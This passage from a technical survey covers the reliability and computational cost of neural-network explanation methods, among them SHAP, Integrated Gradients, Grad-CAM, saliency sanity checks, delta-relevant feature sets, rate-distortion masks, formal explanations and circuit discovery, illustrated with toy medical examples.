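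So the gradient is positive, Integrated Gradients is negative and SHAP is zero for the same feature of the same patient. Explanations of real models disagree in similar ways. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features in the same order.

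Grad-CAM works on images and scores regions rather than pixels. Many image networks contain convolutional layers, each of which produces a stack of grids. A grid records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the last such stack, A¹, A² and so on, and combines the grids into one map:

map = max{0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ}, where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions

The software then stretches this coarse map to the size of the image. In common designs, the last grids have 7 by 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The averaging can also mislead. Suppose a grid has two cells, both with a value of 1, and the gradient is 2 in the left cell and 0 in the right one. The average is 1, so the map marks both cells equally, although a small change in the right one would not affect the output. A later variant, HiResCAM, leaves out the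 averaging for this reason.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP share two properties, or axioms, that seem fair. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the patient and the baseline. For the mole, −0.32 + 1.02 and 0 + 0.7 both equal 0.7, which is the rise in output from −0.5 to 0.2. The gradient and Grad-CAM lack this property. Linearity means that a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. In particular, if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with both properties that also gives equal scores to interchangeable features and zero to features that never affect the output.

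### A rule with three features

Suppose a clinic refers a patient whose mole is growing (x₁) and is also dark (x₂) or irregular (x₃). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)". One patient's mole has all three features, so the input is (1,1,1). The baseline is (0,0,0).

The three features can be added in six orders. Growth changes the output from 0 to 1 when at least one of the other two is already present, which happens in four of the six orders. Darkness does so only in the order growth, darkness, irregularity, and irregularity only in the order growth, irregularity, darkness. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for growth and 1/6 each for darkness and irregularity.

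A gradient needs a smooth function. The function x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃) agrees with the rule on all eight combinations of yes and no, and its gradient at (1,1,1) is 1 for growth and 0 for the other two features. The zeros are correct, because a paler mole would still be irregular and the clinic would still refer it. The SHAP score of 1/6 for darkness is also correct, in the sense that the rule uses darkness. But it would be wrong to conclude from the SHAP score that making this patient's mole paler, with nothing else changed, would change the referral, or from the zero gradient that the rule ignores darkness.

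Integrated Gradients gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for this smooth function, the same as SHAP. But x₁²(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃) also agrees with the rule on all eight combinations, and for this function Integrated Gradients gives 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12. The difference comes from inputs between yes and no, which no patient has. SHAP doesn't use those inputs, but it still depends on the baseline. If we compare the patient with someone whose mole is growing but neither dark nor irregular, the SHAP values become 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Growth gets 0 because both moles are growing. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two features, and conclude that a score means little unless its user knows the baseline.

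### When scores are no better than guessing

Diameter had a SHAP value of zero for this patient in the toy network, but if it were 0.35 instead of 0.6, the score would be −0.05 and the patient would go home. Many users would wrongly infer from the zero that diameter didn't matter for this patient. This inference is common in serious work too. In one study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial.

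Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, who cite that study, proved that no way of reading the scores can reliably avoid such mistakes. They consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves a little around the patient's value, for example whether it rises or falls. The user sees the scores and nothing else about the model. Their theorem has three premises:

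1. The attribution method is complete and linear.
2. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the patient's, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.
3. The class of possible models is rich. It contains functions that rise near the patient and functions that fall there, and these can be made of straight pieces everywhere else.

Suppose the user has a rule for turning scores into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". Its sensitivity is the probability that it recognises a falling output, and its specificity is the probability that it recognises a rising one, each measured on the model where that probability is lowest. The theorem is that the two add up to at most 1. A coin toss, which uses no information about the model, already reaches this limit, with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

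This sketch of the proof uses models that depend only on darkness. Linearity and completeness together force the score for darkness to equal the output at the patient's darkness of 0.7 minus the output at the baseline darkness, for example 0.2. The output can vary freely between those two values. One model's output can start at 0 at the baseline, sink to −0.04 at a darkness of 0.66, and then rise through 0 at 0.7. Its mirror image falls through 0 at 0.7. Both models have a score of zero, and changing the output at the baseline could give both any other score. Since their scores are identical, the user's rule must treat the two models alike. If the rule returns "falling" with probability p, it is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p.

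SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first premise by construction, and most continuous measurements meet the second. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the third, since they can represent any function made of finitely many linear pieces. But the theorem concerns the least favourable network in a class. It does not rule out that training favours networks whose scores are more informative, and a hospital uses one trained network.

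Even an average over simple models can be bad, though. One example is the family of curves f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.75. Any complete score equals 0.25a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31 percent of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight data sets. Five of the data sets were tables, such as credit applications, and three were image collections. The team used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked the predictions by changing the feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in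 almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The team tested single pixels, while doctors look at regions, so the image result is weaker evidence about heatmaps than it may seem. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of features.

People often misquote this theorem. One later paper says it proves that completeness and linearity are incompatible, which is wrong because SHAP has both. The theorem also doesn't cover every method. The same paper that proves it also proves that the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, for small enough changes.

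#### Giving up completeness

One response is to drop completeness, since it is part of the problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, first show how restrictive the usual axioms are. If a method is complete and linear, gives zero to unused features and responds smoothly to changes in the model, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model and small for a nearly linear one. But their bound on it grows with the number of features, so it allows large differences between methods on an image with 50,000 pixels.

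They then rebuild attribution, keeping only linearity. They start with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and let the user choose how to score the features of each one. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous function, so linearity and a continuity condition then determine the scores for all continuous models. Every score takes the form φⱼ = ∫ f dμⱼ, a weighted total of the model's outputs over all possible inputs, so choosing a method means choosing the weights μⱼ.

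One natural choice is to score feature j by the average output when j keeps the patient's value and the other features vary freely. If yes and no are equally likely for each feature in the clinic's rule, growth gets 3/4, and darkness and irregularity get 1/2 each. These scores don't add up to 1, but each is the probability of a referral when we know only that the mole has that feature. (Delta-relevant sets extend this idea by fixing several features and randomising the rest.) We still can't use these scores to answer the question of Bilodeau's group. If a model depends only on darkness, its score for darkness is the output at the patient's own value, whether the output is rising or falling there.

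#### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the task precisely and then running the network on the inputs needed to complete it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more, and suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does. If the output changes by 0.01 somewhere in that range, it must differ from its original value over a stretch of feature values at least 0.01 long. A random value in the range therefore has at least a one in five chance of revealing a change, and ten random values have at least an 89 percent chance. The test never reports a change when the feature has no effect.

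The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates that a sensitivity above 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs. Searching all combinations of pixels in a scan this way is impossible, but a developer who suspects a particular feature can test just that one. DeGrave and colleagues' swap of side markers, for example, took only a few runs.

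### Correlated features and retrained networks

Suppose that in the clinic's records, every dark mole is irregular and every irregular mole is dark. Then "growing and dark", "growing and irregular" and the original rule give the same answer for every patient. But with the zero baseline, their SHAP values are (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the first rule, (1/2, 0, 1/2) for the second and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for the original. These differences come entirely from how the rules treat moles that are dark but regular or pale but irregular, which never appear in the clinic's records.

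*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. If the function's values on every cell matter, SHAP values are informative because they rule out some of the functions that would give the same prediction. If the function may take any values away from the real data, one can adjust it there to produce the desired SHAP values without changing its predictions on real data, so the scores give no information about how the function behaves on data from actual patients.

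Correlated features also make scores depend on chance. A network trained on the clinic's records might settle on "growing and dark" or on "growing and irregular", and nothing in the data favours one over the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by importance. They would like a ranking to have three properties:

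- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two equally acceptable models score some pair of features in opposite orders. A complete ranking must place either darkness or irregularity above the other. A stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The argument is simple, so its importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order.

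Caraker and colleagues trained many models on a standard breast cancer data set and compared how they ranked its features by average SHAP value. The data set has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, which make 435 pairs. Two of the measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. Among 50 models built from decision trees, the order of these two differed in 48 percent of comparisons between two models, close to the 50 percent expected if the order were random. Of all the pairs, 37 percent were unstable, meaning that their order changed in more than a tenth of comparisons. Among 20 small neural networks, 87 percent of pairs were unstable. Recomputing the scores 20 times for one fixed network made only 11 percent of pairs unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks rather than errors in estimating SHAP.

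Correlation alone doesn't cause reversals. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2 percent of the time, because one feature was clearly more important to the models. Some of the instability came from the test cases, which differed from model to model. When the team used the same test cases for all the tree models, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 percent.

Their remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and accept ties. On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals in the ranking within groups of correlated features to below 1 percent. On the breast cancer data, the order of perimeter and area still changed in 30 percent of comparisons with 25 models. It stopped changing with 50, but the team had only 50 models, so every average probably used the same ones.

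How much this matters depends on what someone wants to explain. A scientist who wants to know which measurement predicts cancer should distrust a ranking that a new random seed can reverse. An average over models is more useful for that purpose. A patient whose doctor uses one particular network needs an explanation of that network, which an average over 25 other networks could misdescribe.

### Tests of heatmaps

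Heatmaps can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any faithful method should pass. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heatmaps should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

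Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. A person judging by eye could have mistaken the heatmap of a partly random network for a real explanation.

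Two papers complicated these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights, but that the results may depend on how the random numbers are chosen. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raised the more basic objection that if an image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now passed the test, as its heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed from those of a random network.

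So the test images partly caused the 2018 failure, and the checks alone give little reason to prefer plain gradients to the guided variant. The original warning about judging heatmaps by eye still holds. Passing the checks is also weak evidence that a method highlights the right pixels, since it can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong ones.

#### Do heatmaps find the lesion?

Medical studies often test whether the heatmap marks the disease. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of network on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. One was a 3D convolutional network with Grad-CAM. The other was a transformer, which computes "attention" weights for different parts of its input, and the team displayed these weights as a heatmap. A radiologist with five years of experience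 judged 50 maps per network from each data set, without knowing which network had produced each map.

| | Grad-CAM: right slice | Grad-CAM: core of lesion | Attention: right slice | Attention: core of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

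The convolutional network was a good classifier for two of these tasks, with an AUC of 0.91 on the breast scans and 0.92 on the lung scans. But when used to locate the lesion, its heatmaps nearly always highlighted the wrong place.

The reason is less clear, but Grad-CAM's coarse resolution may explain much of it. The convolutional network shrinks its input in a pooling step and four further blocks. If each halves the number of slices, the original 32 become one, and Grad-CAM can no longer distinguish them. The network may also have relied on something other than the lesion, and a heatmap that pointed elsewhere would then be faithful. Comparing a heatmap with the location of the disease tests its plausibility, but cannot show whether a mismatch is due to the heatmap or the network.

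The attention maps came from a different and more accurate network than the Grad-CAM maps, so the study doesn't show that attention is a better explanation method. The team had also cropped the lung scans so that the nodule was always in the centre, and a map that marked the centre of every scan would have done well on them. The knee scans were not cropped around the tear, and there the attention maps found the right slice in 47 cases but the tear itself in only three. Attention weights also don't necessarily show what a network relied on. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have found quite different weights that lead to nearly the same predictions.

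### Finding shortcuts with heatmaps

Testing faithfulness properly requires knowing what a network bases its predictions on, which researchers can arrange by planting a shortcut. In Sarpong and Commey's version for text, developers add certain words to the training examples so that those words predict the label, confirm that the trained network uses them, and then check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. The test does not depend on a human expert's opinion about which words ought to matter, but the planted shortcut must resemble the ones that developers worry about in practice.

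Attribution has worked best for raising suspicions that someone then tests. In the COVID-19 study, heatmaps led the team to suspect the side markers, and the swap confirmed the suspicion. The heatmaps alone could not have shown whether the markers affected the output, but without the heatmaps the team might have tested something else. Once developers know of a shortcut, they can also steer the network away from it during training. Some have done this by penalizing large gradients on pixels that experts had marked as irrelevant.

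A heatmap without suspicious spots is much weaker evidence. A complete and linear method can give a feature that determines the output a score of zero, as it did for the mole's diameter. Some shortcuts also have no location in the image. Sharpness, one of the shortcuts in COVIDx, is a property of the whole image, so a heatmap could highlight the lungs while the network was responding to how sharp they looked. A developer would have to blur the X-ray slightly and run the network again to detect that.

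## Explanations by small sufficient parts, and the cost of finding them

A relevance score divides the credit for a decision among all the features. Another kind of explanation identifies a small part of the input that was enough for the decision on its own. For example, the clinic might tell a patient that it refers everyone whose mole is both growing and dark. This is easy to check, because a single patient with a growing, dark mole whom the clinic sent home would refute it. It is harder to find a set of features that is both sufficient and small.

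### Sets of features that suffice

If a set of features must settle the decision without exception, it can become very large. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, therefore allow some exceptions. Take a function Φ of d yes-or-no features and a patient x. Choose a set S of features, hold them at the patient's values, and toss a fair coin for each of the others. This gives a random input y that agrees with x on S. The set is delta-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ:

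P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

The clinic's rule was "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)", and the patient's mole was growing (x₁), dark (x₂) and irregular (x₃). The probabilities are as follows:

| Features held fixed | Probability that the patient is still referred |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Growing | 3/4 |
| Dark, or irregular, or both | 1/2 |
| Growing and dark, or growing and irregular | 1 |

With δ = 0.7, growth alone is the smallest relevant set. With δ = 0.9, we need two features, and "growing and dark" is exactly as good as "growing and irregular". Even for a rule this simple, the smallest set may not be unique, and its size depends on the δ we choose.

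Adding a feature to a set can also make the set less likely to preserve the decision. Another patient has a mole that is growing and irregular but pale. The clinic refers this patient too, and growth alone again preserves the referral with probability 3/4. If we also hold the paleness fixed, the probability drops to 1/2, because now only an irregular shape can lead to a referral. Such drops make it harder to search for small sets one feature at a time.

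### Why small sets are hard to find

With three features we can try all eight sets by hand, but 100 features have about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20, so we would need a cleverer method. Complexity theory studies whether such methods exist by classifying problems according to how computing time grows with input size.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can take values that make it true. Such values are easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding them. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time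 algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm if P and NP are different. Most researchers believe they are, but nobody has proved it.

PP is the class of problems about majorities. The standard example is deciding whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true. Finding one setting that works doesn't prove a majority, and in general nobody knows a method much better than counting. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from some class in a single step. NP^PP is the class of problems where a computer with an oracle for PP can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.

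Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists fits this description. A proposed set is the proof, and checking it means counting how many of the random inputs preserve the output, which is a PP question. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the problem is NP^PP-complete for any δ that is at least 1/2 and less than 1, meaning it is in NP^PP and is as hard as any problem in that class.

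The proof starts from a known NP^PP-complete problem. Given a formula whose variables are split into groups A and B, the problem is to decide whether some setting of group A makes the formula true for most settings of group B. An explanation can only hold a feature at the patient's value or release it, so it can't choose freely between 0 and 1. The proof therefore gives every variable in group A a twin and uses an artificial patient for whom the original is 0 and the twin is 1. Holding the original fixed represents choosing 0, and holding the twin fixed represents choosing 1. After the coin tosses, a variable and its twin may disagree. Whenever any pair disagrees, one more coin toss decides whether to flip the output, so these cases come out true exactly half the time and can't push the overall probability above or below one half. That probability therefore exceeds one half only if the choice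 makes the formula true for most settings of group B. Further steps restrict the choice to the group A variables and their twins, and move the threshold from one half to δ.

The theorem is about the worst case over all logical circuits. It also covers neural networks because ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such circuits. A particular trained network may still be easy to explain.

#### Approximate answers

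Accepting a small error makes it much easier to check a given set. About 18,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of features. Sampling fails only for sets whose probability is very close to δ, and in practice few people would care which side of δ those sets fall on.

Finding the set remains hard even if it doesn't have to be the smallest. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof, which we can illustrate with a formula F of ten variables and δ = 0.9. We replace each variable with seven copies and count the variable as 1 only if all seven copies are 1. We then add a separate block of 10,000 inputs. The new function is true if F is true or if every input in the block is 1. The patient has a 1 for every input, so the output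 is "true".

If F is satisfiable, we can fix all copies of the variables that are 1 in a satisfying assignment and release everything else. The other variables will almost certainly be 0, since seven coin tosses rarely all give 1, so F is true with probability at least 92 percent. This explanation needs at most 70 features. If F is not satisfiable, only the block can make the output true. Releasing even one of the block's inputs lowers the probability that the output is true to one half, so the explanation has to contain all 10,000 inputs.

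If a fast algorithm always found a set at most 100 times as large as the smallest, it would return at most 7,000 features when F is satisfiable and at least 10,000 when it is not. We could therefore use it to solve satisfiability. A longer block rules out larger factors in the same way. In general, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. Returning all d features already achieves a factor of d, so no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than that.

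Functions like this one are artificial, and a simple search may well find small sets for a real image classifier. But if the search returns 3,000 pixels, we generally can't tell whether 50 would have been enough.

### Rate-distortion explanation

Macdonald and colleagues therefore use a search that comes without a guarantee, which they call rate-distortion explanation. It replaces the set S by a mask, which has a number sᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature. A value of 1 keeps the feature, 0 replaces it with random noise nᵢ, and values in between mix the two, so that yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ. The method looks for the mask that minimises

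E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²] + λ(s₁ + … + s_d)

The first term is the distortion, the average squared change in the network's output when noise replaces the masked-out features. The second term penalises large masks, with a weight λ that the user chooses. The name comes from data compression theory. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) illustrates the idea with Alice, who has a picture of a monkey and may send Bob only a few pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random, and Alice should choose the pixels so that the classifier still recognises a monkey in the result.

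For the clinic's first patient, with masks of only zeros and ones, the objective is 0.3125 if we keep nothing, 0.125 + λ if we keep growth, and 2λ if we keep growth and darkness. The best explanation has the lowest objective, so it is "growing and dark" when λ = 0.1, "growing" when λ = 0.15, and empty when λ = 0.2.

For an image, the software improves the mask by gradient descent with the network's weights fixed. It can estimate the distortion by averaging over random samples. The original version instead treats the values in each layer as normally distributed and passes only their means and variances to the next layer, which is faster but approximate. The search can end at a mask far from the best one. If the mask is full of intermediate values, someone still has to choose a cut-off to get a set of features, then check the features that remain.

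The 2021 version lets the user set the size of the mask instead of choosing λ. Averaging its masks over several sizes gave better results than the original method on two image benchmarks. The test holds the top-ranked pixels fixed, randomises the others, and measures how quickly the output returns to its original value as more pixels are fixed. The method minimises nearly the same quantity, so its advantage over other heatmaps in this test is weak evidence that it explains networks better in some other sense.

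#### The choice of randomisation

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, compare four ways to fill in the masked parts of an image: a constant, noise, a blurred copy, and content from a generative network. They prefer the generative network because it keeps the image realistic. A classifier has never trained on images that are mostly noise, so its behaviour on them may reveal little about its behaviour on real data. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta prefer plain noise, and warn that filling in content that resembles the data can make it harder to uncover a classifier's reasoning.

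Both views have merit. Suppose again that the dark moles in the clinic's records are exactly the irregular ones, and that a network uses only darkness. If we fill in the other features according to the records, fixing the irregular shape also fixes the darkness, so shape alone counts as a perfect explanation of a network that ignores shape. If we fill them in by independent coin tosses, fixing the shape preserves the output only half the time, while fixing the darkness always preserves it. This correctly identifies darkness as the feature the network uses, but half of the test inputs are moles that never occur.

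Independent noise is therefore better for showing what the network uses, provided that the network's behaviour on strange inputs doesn't distort the result. A realistic filling is better for showing which information about a real patient is enough to predict the output. The difference is serious for shortcuts, because a generator trained on the COVID-19 X-rays could redraw the side marker from other signs of where the image came from. The explanation could then omit a marker that the network relied on.

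#### The choice of representation

Kolek and colleagues also apply masks to descriptions of an image other than its pixels. For an image with two pixels, a and b, their average and half their difference carry the same information as the pixels. This is the simplest example of a wavelet representation. If a network tests whether a is brighter than b, a pixel explanation needs both pixels, while a wavelet explanation needs only the difference. If a network uses only a, the pixel explanation needs one number and the wavelet explanation needs two. The smallest explanation therefore depends on the description as well as on the network.

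For real images, each wavelet coefficient describes detail of a certain size at a certain place. CartoonX, a method from the same group, puts the mask on these coefficients to find the relevant piecewise smooth part of an image, which has smooth areas and sharp boundaries like a cartoon. ShearletX instead uses shearlets, which are elongated and come in many orientations, so a few of them can describe a long edge. Such masks might also reveal some shortcuts that a pixel heatmap misses, such as a network's reliance on sharpness, which depends mostly on the finest wavelet coefficients.

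The framework also applies to sound. For example, masking the frequencies of a recording can show whether a musical instrument classifier depends more on the strength of each frequency or on its phase (the timing of its wave). The choice of representation affects the explanation, so two explanations can be compared by size only if they use the same representation.

### Explanations with a proof

If a wrong explanation could do harm, a user may want a proof that the chosen features settle the decision whatever values the other features take. Researchers call an explanation with such a proof a formal explanation. They obtain the proof from a verifier, a solver that either proves a property of a trained network for a whole region of inputs or finds a counterexample. They often let the other features vary only within a limited distance of their original values, because otherwise the explanation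 would have to include nearly every feature.

The standard algorithm starts with all features fixed and goes through them one by one. It releases a feature if the verifier proves that the decision still can't change, and otherwise keeps it fixed. For n features, this takes n calls to the verifier. No feature in the final set can be released, but a completely different set might be much smaller. Finding the smallest set can take up to 2ⁿ calls, and each call requires solving an NP-hard problem.

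*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by restricting the type of network. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, so the features cannot interact. Suppose a patient's score is 1.25 above the threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Fixing only the feature worth 0.9 leaves a possible drop of 1.2, so this one feature is a complete explanation. The standard algorithm could release that feature first and then have to keep the other three.

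In an additive model it is always best to fix the features with the largest possible drops. The new algorithm therefore uses the verifier to rank the features by their possible drop, which involves only the small networks, and then finds the right number of features by repeated halving. The team compared it on three tables of data with the standard algorithm, which they ran with two different orders of features:

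| Data | Features in explanation, new method | Features, standard method | Time, new method | Time, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 16.3 to 16.6 | 36 s | 635 to 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 3.8 to 12.4 | 133 s | 408 to 474 s |
| Home equity loans | 5.6 | 9.5 to 15.6 | 318 s | 146 to 250 s |

The explanations were much shorter in most comparisons. The paper also reports large gains in speed, but on the loan data the new method was slower than the standard one.

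Bassan and colleagues then replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. This took only five to seven seconds and gave even shorter explanations, but the verifier confirmed just 31 percent of them on the credit data and 25 percent on the loan data. The rest probably leave out a feature that matters at some value between the test points.

These methods remain limited to fairly small networks. On the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, the standard algorithm needed about 21 seconds per feature. At that speed, an image with 50,000 pixels would take about 12 days. Each verifier call would also be much slower on a network that classifies such images. According to the paper, verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

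### How the definition changes the difficulty

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) combines earlier results with new ones to show how much the difficulty of finding an explanation depends on the exact definition of one. The paper compares neural networks with other models, including decision trees, which are flow charts of questions about single features. In the table below, "Σ₂ᵖ-hard" means at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is larger.

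| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest set that settles one decision with certainty | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Find the smallest set of features whose change can flip one decision | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Find a delta-relevant set for one decision, with no smaller delta-relevant set inside it | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find such a set when δ is an average over all inputs | Polynomial time, if the features are independent | Polynomial time, on a finite data set |

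The last two rows differ because adding a feature can lower the probability for a single patient. Suppose two blood values can each be low, medium or high, and a rule refers everyone except patients with exactly one high value. Consider a patient with two high values, and let δ be 0.5. If we release one value, the patient is still referred only if that value is high again, which has probability 1/3. An algorithm that releases features one at a time therefore stops immediately and keeps both. But if we release both together, the probability of referral is 5/9, so the empty set would have been enough.

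Averaging over all patients removes this problem, because extra information about a patient never makes the decision less predictable on average. For the clinic's rule on moles, the average probability is 53 percent with no features fixed, 81 percent with growth fixed, and 88 percent with growth and darkness fixed. If releasing any one feature lowers the average below δ, releasing more can't raise it back to δ, so the one-at-a-time algorithm works.

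However, an average set shows only which features the network generally needs, while a patient may want to know about her own case. The result for neural networks also relies on probabilities measured on a finite data set, by comparing each patient with others who have the same values for the fixed features. If a blood value has so many decimals that no two patients share it, each patient matches only herself, and that single value counts as a perfect explanation of every decision. A hospital would have to group the values into ranges first, and the explanation would then depend on the ranges.

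A weaker definition can also make the problem easier for a single patient. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) accept any delta-relevant set that stops being delta-relevant when any one feature is removed, even if it would stay delta-relevant with two removed together. For decision trees, they can find such a set in polynomial time. In their experiments, these sets usually contained no smaller delta-relevant set, so users lost little by accepting the weaker definition.

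Simple models can become hard to explain when combined. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, which are groups of models that vote. For a single linear model, which only weighs and adds up features, the smallest sufficient set is easy to find by ranking the features, much as in the additive networks. With just two linear models, finding this set is already intractable. Intuitively, a feature may matter a lot for one model and hardly at all for the other, so no single ranking works. Ensembles of a few decision trees are easier, and several kinds of explanation remain tractable for them, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for one tree.

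### Circuits inside the network

Researchers apply the same idea to the network's internal parts. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to be responsible for one of its behaviours. Researchers test a candidate circuit by patching, which means running the network with all activations outside the circuit replaced by zero, by their average, or by the values they take on other inputs. If the output stays close enough to the original, the circuit counts as faithful. A common algorithm for finding circuits starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as what remains still passes the test.

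Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the possible outcomes with a toy network. It has two yes-or-no inputs and six components, and it combines the components with "exclusive or" (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

Equal components cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a faithful circuit can be minimal:

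| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

#### The cost of finding a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed many versions of this search for standard layered networks. Most are intractable, many remain so even when certain properties of the network or the circuit are small, and many are also hard to approximate. The search for a quasi-minimal circuit is one of the tractable versions. If components are removed in some fixed order, removing one of them must at some point break the circuit,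 because the full network is faithful and the empty one is not. Repeated halving finds that component. For a network with a million components this takes about 20 tests, while the one-at-a-time algorithm takes a million. But a quasi-minimal circuit may be nearly as large as the network, since only one of its components has to be indispensable.

Most circuit searches also test faithfulness only on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead give a verifier the network and a copy of the circuit, both receiving the same input, and use it to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a region. They can also prove that the circuit stays faithful for every value the patched components could take in that region. In experiments on standard image networks from the verification literature, their circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by sampling, which could become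 unfaithful after tiny changes to the input.

#### Several circuits for one behaviour

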